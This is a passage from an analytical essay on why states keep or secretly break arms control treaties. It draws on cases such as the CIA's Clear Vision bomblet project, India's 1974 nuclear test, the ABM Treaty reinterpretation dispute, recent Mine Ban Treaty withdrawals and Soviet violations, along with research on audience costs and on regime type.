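In Clear Vision, a project that began in 1997, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet "bomblet", a miniature bomb that releases germs in a fine mist, after its spies had failed to get a real one. The copy lacked a fuse and other parts. Meanwhile, a Pentagon team used ordinary commercial equipment to build a small germ factory in the Nevada desert, to see how easily a terrorist could do the same. Both teams tested with harmless substances. In the third project, which was still only a plan, the Pentagon wanted to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had created, because the strain had defeated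 Russia's vaccine in hamsters and might also defeat the American one.

Whether any of this broke the Biological Weapons Convention depends on what each project was for. The treaty bans germs of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful purpose, which leaves room for work on vaccines. It separately bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", but it doesn't define defensive research.

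Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that Clear Vision was legal because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The wording partly supports both sides. The CIA made its copy to measure a danger, which isn't a hostile purpose, but the Soviet original was designed for war. The anthrax plan and the Nevada factory are easier to defend, since testing a vaccine is clearly protective and the factory never produced a dangerous germ.

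James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". That is probably the best short verdict, although the bomblet comes close to being illegal. Leonard thought the experiments should have been done openly, because secrecy leads others to assume the worst. Some Clinton administration officials said that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had carried out all three projects. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations in which parties to the treaty are supposed to describe their biodefence work, although that commitment is political and not legally binding.

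Secrecy also weakened supervision inside the government. Neither a president nor voters can restrain a programme they don't know exists. Former officials told the reporters that the Pentagon had never informed the White House about the germ factory, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes, although he took an intense interest in germ weapons. A CIA spokesman replied that the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant committees of Congress. He was speaking only about the CIA's work, so the accounts may not conflict.

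At Grimes's lower rate, a secret that 500 people know would have less than a 1 percent chance of leaking in four years. Nobody has published how many people knew about these projects, and one leak proves little. But officials who had already argued over the legality of the work, and sometimes lost, probably had more reason to talk to a reporter than the average employee in Grimes's model.

The administration acknowledged the research on the day the story appeared. A White House spokesman called it purely defensive (RFE/RL 2001), and the Pentagon's spokeswoman said the country had complied with the treaty "in all instances" (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). A headline in press coverage collected by the Acronym Institute (2001) suggests that the plan worried some Russians. But Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found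 little response abroad, even though the United States had rejected a draft enforcement agreement for the same treaty only weeks earlier. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article, and someone later posted anthrax to politicians and journalists. The article stopped neither the Pentagon's anthrax work, which newspapers reported was going ahead by late October, nor Clear Vision, which the CIA had ended the year before.

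### India's peaceful bomb

A democracy can also keep a nuclear secret from its press and parliament if few enough people know it. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert in Rajasthan. Only about 75 scientists and engineers had worked on it since 1967. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision with a handful of scientists and personal advisers. Her foreign minister had about two days' notice, and her defence minister learned of the test only afterwards. Indian newspapers didn't find out in advance, and the test also surprised American intelligence.

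That is roughly what Grimes's model predicts. At his lower rate, the chance that at least one of 75 people leaks a secret within seven years is about 0.2 percent. Even at the FBI rate, the chance is only 12 percent.

India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but before the treaty existed it had promised to use the CIRUS research reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The plutonium came from this reactor, which Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement. The United States, which provided the reactor's heavy water, had obtained a similar assurance. Canada had no inspectors at the reactor to check that India kept its promise.

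India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a description that was more plausible then than it sounds now. Both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosions for purposes such as excavation and gas extraction, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. The 1956 agreement did not define "peaceful" or mention explosions, and India argued that it had complied.

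Canada held that no explosive device could count as peaceful, because one that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied facilities or material for an explosive. The United States had given a similar warning the year before. India therefore knew how its suppliers understood the promise, but Gandhi never accepted their interpretation.

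Canada has the stronger argument. The vague wording leaves India a legal defence, but not a very convincing one. A supplier that asks for a promise of peaceful use is trying to avoid helping to build a bomb, and in 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the project's lead scientists, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

Canada and the United States could issue warnings because Indian officials had said openly that they were studying peaceful explosions. But the small circle around Gandhi concealed how far the work had gone and when the test would take place. If a newspaper had revealed this in 1973, Canada could have threatened to cut off aid while the threat might still have stopped the test. The penalties came only after the test. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, and the main supplier countries began to coordinate controls on their exports.

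The test was popular in India, so publicity brought Gandhi little trouble at home. Perkovich (1998), in *Think Again*, argues that publicity can make a nuclear programme harder to end. Once people know about it, laboratories, officers and local economies come to depend on it openly, and politicians who want to give it up look weak. Sweden and Switzerland abandoned secret programmes without a public debate, and South Africa's president decided to dismantle its weapons before parliament knew they existed. Perkovich finds that only two democracies with publicly known programmes, Argentina and Brazil, reversed course. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of publicity, because programmes tend to become public once they are advanced, when they are harder to abandon anyway.

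### When publicity deters

These cases can't show how often publicity deters violations, because a government that gives up an idea for fear of the newspapers leaves no scandal for historians to find. They do show governments adapting to the risk of a leak. The German army and Gandhi both went ahead with forbidden work, but the army hid its work abroad under false names and Gandhi kept her circle small.

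How much that care burdens a programme depends on the weapon. India could build a single device with 75 people because the reactor staff didn't need to know what the plutonium was for. A leader planning a programme that needs thousands of people who understand its purpose should expect a leak sooner or later, especially if some of them think the work is wrong.

Even then, exposure deters a leader only if they expect someone with power to object. Voters may not object if they resent the treaty or like the weapon. The treaty partner matters more because it can punish the violation even when the public at home approves. But if the partner would rather keep the deal, as Britain did in 1926, better information makes no difference.

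Even when nobody is willing to punish a violation, a foreign government that reads about it can strengthen its own defences or ask for inspections, although it may misjudge what it has learned. The Allies had years of warning about German rearmament, but War on the Rocks blames Western leaders for badly underestimating Germany's military technology in the late 1930s, while Koch and colleagues blame them, and France in particular, for overestimating Germany's overall strength.

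If judges and the public regard a violation as a national secret, the leaker is likely to be punished instead of the government. Whistleblower laws, including recent ones for staff at AI companies, are meant to shift that risk away from the leaker. For classified weapons work, these laws usually protect people who report to approved officials but not those who go to a newspaper. That may help if a single agency is cheating without the government's knowledge, as the German army was for part of the 1920s, but it helps much less if the officials who receive the report approved the cheating.

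## Legislatures, voters and changes of government

In a democracy, voters can punish a leader at the next election for an exposed violation, and legislators can act sooner by cutting off funding. But an election can also bring in a government that dislikes the treaty.

### Why fear of voters can drive a breach underground

The theory of audience costs took its standard form in a 1994 article by the political scientist James Fearon about international crises. In Fearon's model, two governments confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The longer a leader holds out before backing down, the larger the penalty at home. A leader who keeps going anyway is probably willing to fight, and the other side can infer this. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders pay bigger penalties than dictators, which makes their threats more believable.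 (Some autocrats also have to answer to party colleagues or generals.)

Fearon's theory concerns leaders who threaten to act, whereas a party to an arms control agreement promises not to do something. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) argue that voters who value consistency should punish leaders for breaking either kind of commitment. In their survey experiment, Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, though researchers still dispute how reliable this effect is.

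The leaders in Fearon's model also back down in public, whereas a leader who wants a banned weapon can build it in secret. Suppose the weapon is worth 10 to the leader, keeping the agreement is worth 0, and voters impose a penalty P if they learn of a breach. An open breach is then worth 10 − P. Hiding the breach takes effort that lowers the payoff by 2 and still leaves a 20 percent chance of exposure, so a secret breach is worth 8 − 0.2P on average.

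The leader cheats openly if P is below 2.5 and keeps the agreement if P is above 40. In between, the best choice is to cheat in secret, so if voters became somewhat angrier about violations, a leader who had been cheating openly could start hiding it instead. A higher chance of exposure narrows this range. If the chance is 50 percent, cheating in secret is best only when P is between 4 and 16.

The example assumes that voters punish the breach but not the lie. Some political scientists think that voters also punish leaders heavily for lying if the lie is exposed, which would make hiding a breach less attractive. But Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2022) find in *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?* that people who accept lying in everyday life are less willing to punish leaders for it.

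### Do voters punish broken security agreements?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 2,529 Americans in May 2020, reported in *Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt 2022). Each person read that a future US government had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. In the chemical weapons version, an expert body reported that the United States had failed to destroy its stockpile. Some people read nothing more. Others read that the government had apologised or recommitted itself to the treaty, had blamed and fired a low-level bureaucrat, or had attacked the rules, for instance by saying that American interests came first.

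All three kinds of response raised support for the government compared with silence. After an apology or a promise to do better, the share of people who expected another violation fell from over 60 percent to 45 percent. Attacking the rules made the government look less law-abiding, but it raised agreement that the government looks out for its citizens by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. A finding that the government had complied after all raised support more than any of the responses did. The effects were much the same for all three treaties.

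Voters do seem to mind a breach, but a government can persuade them to be less angry about it. The chemical weapons scenario was partly real, since in May 2020 the United States was eight years past its deadline for destroying its stockpile. There is little sign that any president lost votes over the delay.

Secrecy itself bothers Americans only a little. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) reports three experiments, each with 1,000 people, about American help for foreign rebels and similar interventions. In the first experiment, keeping the operation secret from the public lowered approval by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Once people learned how the operation had turned out, the penalty shrank to less than 0.2, whereas success raised approval by 1.2. If military experts had agreed that secrecy served no purpose, the penalty was about 0.5 even after people knew the outcome. None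 of these operations broke a treaty, so the results may not fully apply to cheating on arms control agreements. Still, a leader who expects a secret weapon to work, and to look necessary afterwards, could reasonably hope to be forgiven.

Excuses may work less well when a leader abandons an ally. Xu, Quek and Souva (2023), in *Reneging on alliances*, tested several ways of avoiding blame that help leaders who back down from a threat, and found that none helped leaders who broke a formal alliance. Voters were more forgiving only when keeping the promise would have been a heavy burden. Morse and Pratt's results may differ because voters can easily picture an abandoned ally, while keeping a stockpile that should have been destroyed harms nobody in particular.

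How people react to a violation also depends on their views of the policy. In an experiment on trade agreements, Chaudoin (2012) found that Americans who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little to news that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade reacted. Americans have long known little about nuclear arms control, so more of them might be persuaded that a violation matters. But people seldom choose a president over a subject on which they have no opinion.

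Leaders can often ignore even clear voter preferences. In a survey by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, two thirds of Americans, including most Republicans, opposed leaving the INF Treaty, but the Trump administration left it anyway. Supporters may also change their minds to match their leader's position. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports that Republican support for the Paris climate agreement was 9.3 points lower after the 2025 withdrawal than before.

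### The fight over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the late 1980s, the US Senate stopped President Ronald Reagan from acting on a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The dispute began with his Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build a partly space-based defence against nuclear missiles.

Article V of the treaty banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles. But Article II defined a missile defence system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which were the technologies of 1972. The two governments agreed in an attached statement to discuss limits on future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

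On the traditional, narrow reading, the word "currently" only introduced examples, so Article V banned space-based lasers too. The attached statement then applied only to fixed, land-based systems, the only kind the treaty allowed the two sides to develop. On the broad reading, Article V covered only the technologies of 1972, so the United States could develop and test lasers in space and would have to talk to the Soviet Union only before deploying them.

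Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading on television on 6 October 1985, relying on an analysis by the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer. After allies and Congress protested, Secretary of State George Shultz said eight days later that the broad reading was fully justified but that the programme would stay within the narrow one. This calmed the allies, but the administration remained free to adopt the broad reading whenever a test required it.

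Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat known as a hawk on defence, took up the legal question. Senators pressed the administration to show them the classified negotiating record, and it eventually did. The Democrats won control of the Senate in November 1986, and Nunn became chairman of its Armed Services Committee. When the administration seemed about to adopt the broad reading in February 1987, he warned Reagan in a letter that doing so would cause a constitutional confrontation.

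Nunn presented his review in three speeches that March. In the first, he reported that Nixon administration officials had described the narrow reading to senators in 1972, before the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. In the second, he argued that both governments had behaved for years as if the narrow reading were correct. In the third, he concluded that the negotiating record was ambiguous in places but on balance also supported the narrow reading.

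Sofaer replied with the serious point that the Soviet negotiators had never clearly accepted a ban on future technologies. If so, the narrow reading would bind the United States to something the other side had not promised. Nunn answered partly on the evidence and partly on constitutional grounds. He argued that if a president could tell the Senate a treaty meant one thing and later decide it meant another, the Senate's consent would be worthless. He was surely right about that, whatever the Soviet negotiators had thought.

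Congress settled the matter by restricting funds. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin added a provision to the annual defence bill that barred spending on tests outside the narrow reading unless Congress approved them. Republicans blocked the bill for about four months. In September 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 to keep the provision, and in November the two sides compromised. The final law mentioned neither reading, but it funded only tests that the Pentagon had listed in a report that April, all of which complied with the narrow one. Congress passed similar limits in the following years, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading.

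The Senate also tried to prevent a repetition when it approved the INF Treaty in May 1988. It voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition that the United States would interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. Any later change would need the Senate's agreement or a new law. Reagan objected that the condition could not change the Constitution's division of powers, but he brought the treaty into force.

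It helped the Senate that the administration had announced the new reading on television, that the tests were expensive enough to need separate funding from Congress, and that the 1972 hearings were on record. Party control also mattered, since Congress passed no such limit while Reagan's party held the Senate majority.

Over the same years, Congress failed to notice that White House staff were breaking another of its spending limits. In 1984 it had barred intelligence agencies from supporting the military operations of rebels in Nicaragua. Members of the National Security Council staff got money instead from foreign governments, private donors and the profits of secret arms sales to Iran. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales in November 1986. The Iran-Contra affair broke no arms control agreement, but it took place under the same president and Congress as the missile defence dispute.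 The power to cut off money does little to help legislators if they don't know about a programme, or if it is cheap enough to pay for out of another budget.

### Does a new government keep the old one's promises?

Most of the statistical evidence on whether democracies keep agreements after an election concerns military alliances. Researchers had noted that democratic alliances last longer, but Gartzke and Gleditsch thought this proved little, since an alliance can last for decades without being tested. As part of their case against democracies in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, they looked instead at whether members of defence pacts joined their allies' wars, and found that democracies were less likely to do so.

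Their main test did not consider what each treaty required, according to *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015). A country that promised to help only against a particular enemy has not broken its word if it stays out of a war against another enemy. When the United States joined an alliance for Southeast Asia in the 1950s, for example, it limited its obligation to "communist aggression", so that it would not have to defend Pakistan against India.

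Democracies limit their obligations in alliances more often than other states do. Chiba and colleagues examined 536 alliances from 1815 to 2003, about a third of which only required members to consult each other in a crisis. The estimated chance that an alliance required only consultation was 20 percent if none of its founding members was a democracy, 35 percent if half were, and 55 percent if all were. Among the 260 alliances with a duty of defence, those with more democratic members were also more likely to restrict when that duty applied, although this result was weaker in some checks.

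Chiba and colleagues think that democratic leaders expect broken promises to hurt them, and so make promises they can keep. This weakens Gartzke and Gleditsch's finding, but democracies also deserve less credit for their good record, which comes partly from promising less. In arms control, democracies may therefore insist on narrow definitions, short durations and easy exits.

A change of government seems to do less harm to international commitments in democracies than in autocracies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. When a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the last one had, autocracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its agreed end, but the change made no difference in democracies.

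Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, later found that democracies were also steadier than autocracies in their United Nations votes and economic sanctions. They attribute this to how democracies choose leaders and make policy, which limits leaders' desire and opportunity to change course. In trade, however, new leaders with different supporters brought changes in democracies and autocracies alike.

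Another possibility is that democracies look like reliable allies because they tend to be in peaceful regions. In a summary of their research on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Nieman and Gibler note that democracies cluster in regions such as Western Europe, where allies rarely have to fight for each other because borders were settled long ago. When they account for this, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. They cite France, which abandoned its ally Czechoslovakia in 1938 although both were democracies.

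These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure somewhat different things. Democracies probably end alliances less abruptly, but are probably not much more willing to fight when an alliance becomes dangerous. Neither result directly concerns covert cheating, so the alliance evidence is more useful for predicting open withdrawal from arms control agreements.

### Democracies that left

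The recent American record on arms control looks less steady than the alliance studies suggest. Bill Clinton had defended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in his first year in office. Under Donald Trump, the United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. In November 2020 it also left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Joe Biden had criticised that withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin.

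Congress could do very little about these exits. The Senate has to approve a treaty, but the constitution doesn't mention leaving one, and Bush did not ask for approval to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued him over it, a federal judge dismissed the case. Congress had stopped Reagan from testing lasers in space under the same treaty, but it could not stop Bush from ending it. Before the Open Skies withdrawal, Congress passed a law that required the Trump administration to warn it 120 days before giving formal notice. The administration gave notice without waiting and argued that the law was unconstitutional.

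Voters might still punish a leader for withdrawing from a treaty. In *The art of uncommitment*, Levin and Kobayashi (2022) find that American leaders would often lose support for leaving an alliance in peacetime, and suggest that this may be one reason some alliances have lasted. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization*, a 2023 survey study, finds that polarising messages can weaken public support for allies, which would reduce the loss of support a leader faces for leaving. Arms control treaties have less protection than alliances because they have no troops abroad and no ally to object publicly.

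American policy has changed even more often where no treaty applies. The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws landmines that explode when a person steps on or near them. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted American use of such mines, but in 2024 it announced that it would send some to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the 2022 policy in December 2025 and allowed use anywhere in the world, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026). These changes fit Gartzke and Gleditsch's doubts about the informal promises of democracies.

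Five European democracies then left the Mine Ban Treaty itself, more than had ever left a humanitarian disarmament treaty before. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal because the threat to states bordering Russia and Belarus had grown (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister announced the same intention two weeks later. The five governments gave formal notice between late June and late August. The Baltic states were out by the end of December, and the last six-month notice period ended in February 2026.

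Domestic checks worked as designed in these countries, in that parliaments debated withdrawal openly and opponents had their say. Wareham and Lodenius (2025), in *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk*, called the exits a catastrophic step backwards and argued that they would endanger civilians without making the countries safer. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* criticised the governments for giving vague reasons that seemed meant to shut down public scrutiny. But the parliaments backed withdrawal by large majorities. Institutions that might have exposed a secret stockpile did nothing to keep the countries in the treaty once most politicians wanted to leave.

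The exits also fit Nieman and Gibler's argument. Finland and Poland joined the ban only in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote, and they kept it until the threat became serious. However, none of the five broke a commitment to Russia, which never joined the treaty. The partners they disappointed were mostly distant countries that Finnish mines did not threaten. At the members' annual meeting in December 2025, these countries could do little more than express "regret" in the final report. New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama thought that wording was too weak.

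### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, has been fighting a full-scale invasion by Russia, which is not a member. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members rejected the suspension at their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. The treaty's text supports their position, since it has no provision for suspension. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the conflict ends.

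International law generally allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, such as a full-scale invasion, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty plainly foresaw war. They wrote its withdrawal rule to stop members from leaving when they most wanted to use mines.

The better view is therefore that the treaty still binds Ukraine, and that Ukraine violates it by acquiring or using the mines. But Ukraine told the other members what it was doing, and the United States had publicly announced the transfer of mines the year before, so this is not covert cheating. Morally, the case is closer to Finland's withdrawal than to the Soviet germ-weapons programme, since Finland also decided that it needed mines but had the luck to be at peace at the time.

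Ukraine's position also shows a drawback of making treaties hard to leave. A clause restricting withdrawal will probably not stop a government that believes its survival is at stake. If that government cannot leave lawfully, it has to choose between violating the treaty openly and doing so secretly. Ukraine could act openly because its friends were sympathetic. A country that expected sanctions for the same announcement would have more reason to hide its violation.

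### The open leaver and the hidden cheat

A treaty partner is usually safer with a state that leaves openly than with one that cheats in secret, mainly because the partner gets time to respond. How useful that time is depends on how long the partner needs to prepare a defence or a matching weapon. The partner has the notice period plus the time the departing state then takes to field the new weapon. After Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, the United States took more than two and a half years to put its first long-range interceptor missile into a silo in Alaska. Russia had plenty of time to adjust, and the day after the treaty ended it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to reduce nuclear warheads.

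The end of the INF Treaty allows a comparison between alleged secret cheating and open withdrawal. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, and Russia denied it. If the accusation is right, Russia had years to develop the missile while the United States kept to the limits. The United States gave Russia six months' notice of its withdrawal in February 2019. But it tested a formerly banned missile only 16 days after the treaty ended, so notice is less useful if a state can do most of the preparation while it is still a member.

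Open withdrawal can also lead to a bigger arsenal than cheating would. A state that cheats has to keep its programme small and may not dare to test the weapon or train many soldiers to use it. A state that has withdrawn can build as many weapons as it likes. Finland, Lithuania and Poland, for example, all planned to start producing landmines. Open withdrawal may therefore be more dangerous than cheating for a partner that could cope with a few hidden weapons but not with a large arsenal.

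Withdrawal can also end monitoring, even for countries that wanted to stay in the treaty. Russia followed the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, so European members lost their right to fly over Russian territory two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

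## Why some autocracies comply and others cheat

Autocracies differ in how easily their leaders can be removed, and this could affect treaty compliance as much as the absence of free elections. Koch and colleagues conclude from four case studies that authoritarian governments are more likely than democracies to break arms control agreements, because they are secretive, answer only to themselves and tolerate no dissent. That description fits Iraq under Saddam Hussein well, but it fits the Soviet Union of 1964 less well, since the leaders of the ruling party forced Nikita Khrushchev to retire that October. All four cases are also violations, including one by democratic Weimar Germany, so they could not include an autocracy that kept its agreements.

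### Who can remove an autocrat

The political scientist Jessica Weeks classifies autocracies by the people around the leader. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Jessica Weeks* outlines her scheme, in which "bosses" and "strongmen" are personalist autocrats who rule unchecked. Other officers can check the head of a junta, and other politicians can check the head of a party "machine".

An official who joins a plot against the leader gains if enough colleagues join too, and may die if they don't. Asking them to join is dangerous if the leader runs the secret police, and pointless if they owe him their jobs and would lose them if he fell. Khrushchev lacked this kind of control over his colleagues. The plotters won over the KGB before they acted, and nearly all senior officials kept their posts after his removal.

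Weeks found that in military disputes, threats from most kinds of autocracy are about as credible as threats from democracies. She argues that insiders can punish a leader who bluffs, much as voters can. Threats from personalist leaders, who have no such insiders to fear, are less credible.

In principle, the same insiders could punish a leader for breaking a treaty. Those who sit on the committee that approved a secret weapons programme already know about it, while voters would have to learn of it from the press. But insiders who approved a violation are unlikely to object to it.

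### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

Most earlier statistical studies found that regime type made little or no difference to whether a state tried to build nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argue that these studies missed an effect because they lumped all autocracies together.

Way and Weeks argue that personalist rulers have more to gain from nuclear weapons. These rulers fear coups, so they keep their armies weak, which leaves them open to foreign attack. A nuclear programme can protect them with less risk of a coup because it relies on scientists, who are less likely than generals to turn on the ruler. Few people can block the spending. North Korea, for example, kept paying for its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved. Such rulers may also worry less about sanctions, although Way and Weeks cite research that found sanctions destabilise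 personalist dictators more than other autocrats.

Way and Weeks measure personalism up to 1999 with eight questions from the political scientist Barbara Geddes's data on autocracies. These include whether high office depends on the leader's favour, whether the leader personally controls the security forces, and whether the politburo or its equivalent is a rubber stamp. For later years, they rely on another researcher's update. Stalin and Mao count as personalist, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s, do not. Iran never counts as personalist, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though many scholars would disagree.

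Way and Weeks then looked at how often each kind of regime was pursuing nuclear weapons between 1946 and 2009, using two lists of dates because researchers disagree about when some programmes began and ended. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 7 percent of their years in power, compared with 2.1 percent for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 percent.

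Personalist regimes might differ from others in ways unrelated to the leader's power, so Way and Weeks adjusted for each country's number of neighbours, military and industrial resources, and income, and left out countries with very small economies. After these adjustments, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing nuclear weapons were 4.95 times those of other regimes on the first list and 6.11 times on the second. The true figures could be much smaller or larger, since the standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 20 and 1.1 to 33.

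A slow programme adds to the count every year it continues, and Libya's unsuccessful one lasted from 1970 to 2003 on the first list. Way and Weeks therefore also analysed programme starts alone. Personalist regimes were 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely as other regimes to start a programme in a given year, depending on the dates and adjustments used. But the lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and four of the eight estimates are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

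The estimated odds for other autocracies were 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as for democracies, but the data are too limited to distinguish this from no difference.

These figures come from a January 2012 draft. The published version, *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014), also concludes that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but its abstract gives no rates or odds to compare with the draft's. Part of the effect may also come from who becomes a personalist leader. Many are former rebels, who seem more likely than other leaders to want nuclear weapons.

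A ruler can pursue nuclear weapons without breaking a treaty. Stalin and Mao began their programmes before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and Pakistan never joined it. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the study suggests that personalist rulers value the weapon more (a higher W) or suffer less if caught (a higher V).

Personalist rulers are also bad at building the weapons they want. *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Braut-Hegghammer, Good Authority, 2016) describes how Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi weakened the institutions that their nuclear programmes needed. Gaddafi dismantled much of the Libyan state. Some of his nuclear staff stopped coming to work because of the commute, and others took second jobs because their pay was so low. Iraq came much closer to a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, but the programme's managers concealed major failures and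 delays from Saddam. He realised that they weren't telling him everything, but he had no institution that could audit them.

This inefficiency ought to make cheating less attractive. In the worked example from Coe and Vaynman's model, the less visible state had a 10 percent chance of success in each period and a 69 percent chance of getting the weapon before anyone found out. If its chance of success in each period were only 3 percent, its chance of getting the weapon undetected would fall to 38 percent, and it would do better to comply. But a dictator who doesn't know how slow his programme is may cheat even when he would do better to comply, and neither Saddam nor Gaddafi had a realistic idea of how long the work would take.

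### The Soviet Union and Russia under different treaties

Regime type can't explain why a government keeps one agreement while breaking another. The Soviet Union did both in the late 1980s under a single leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. By the middle of 1991, with American inspectors watching, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States. The main American complaint was that the Soviet Union had quietly given some missiles of a banned type to its East European allies before signing.

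Meanwhile, the Soviet germ-weapons programme was near its peak. Soviet leaders had expanded it in the 1970s, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspected a programme for years, but they learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

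A large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, visibly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar further inland could help to guide a nationwide missile defence. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet leadership reportedly decided in 1979 to build this one more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced northeast, across Soviet territory, and its taller building was about 80 metres tall. American intelligence found it in July 1983, probably a year or more after construction began. The Soviet government said that the radar would track objects in space, but even critics of the Reagan administration's policy found this explanation unconvincing.

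Former Soviet officials say that the radar was meant to fill a gap in early-warning coverage. A legal site existed at Norilsk, in the far north, but building on permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. The former officials say the government knew that the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty, and expected the United States to notice the breach and dismiss it as a technicality. If they are right, the Soviet Union broke one of its most important treaties largely to save on construction costs. Pentagon officials suspected instead that the Soviet Union had picked the site to help run a missile defence, but members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought the radar poorly suited to that.

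Russia's more recent record is also mixed. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Koch and colleagues note that the Obama administration consistently certified Russia as compliant, although it had some unresolved questions. Over the same period, the administration accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, whose inspections had ended in 2001. American officials said that Russia had tested the disputed missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty permitted some tests of each kind, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned missile.

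Compliance with New START later became harder to judge because inspections stopped during the pandemic and Russia refused to resume them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. American officials thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Why the same state did both

Differences in how easily violations could be detected explain most of this record. The Soviet Union destroyed missiles in front of inspectors, and Russia kept New START's limits while inspectors could check them. The germ programme was not subject to inspections, and much of its equipment could pass for equipment used to make vaccines. According to the United States, Russia started testing its banned missile only after the INF inspections had ended.

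However, governments more readily accept inspections of weapons they have already decided to give up, so inspections don't fully explain compliance. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that Soviet leaders had long feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system. In the mid-1980s they came to think they needed less secrecy. But inspections of germ laboratories would have revealed a violation that had gone on for more than a decade, while Gorbachev had no comparable secret to protect at the missile sites.

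The radar is the clearest exception, since Soviet leaders expected the Americans to find it. They doubted that the United States would do much about it, and they were partly right. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past commitments an "essential prerequisite" for future agreements, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. Egel and Vaynman cite this history to argue that past cheating need not prevent a worthwhile new deal. That may be so, but the signing also gave Soviet leaders reason to think that they could cheat on one treaty and still get the next. But the United States insisted for six years that the radar be fully dismantled, and Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, agreed in September 1989.

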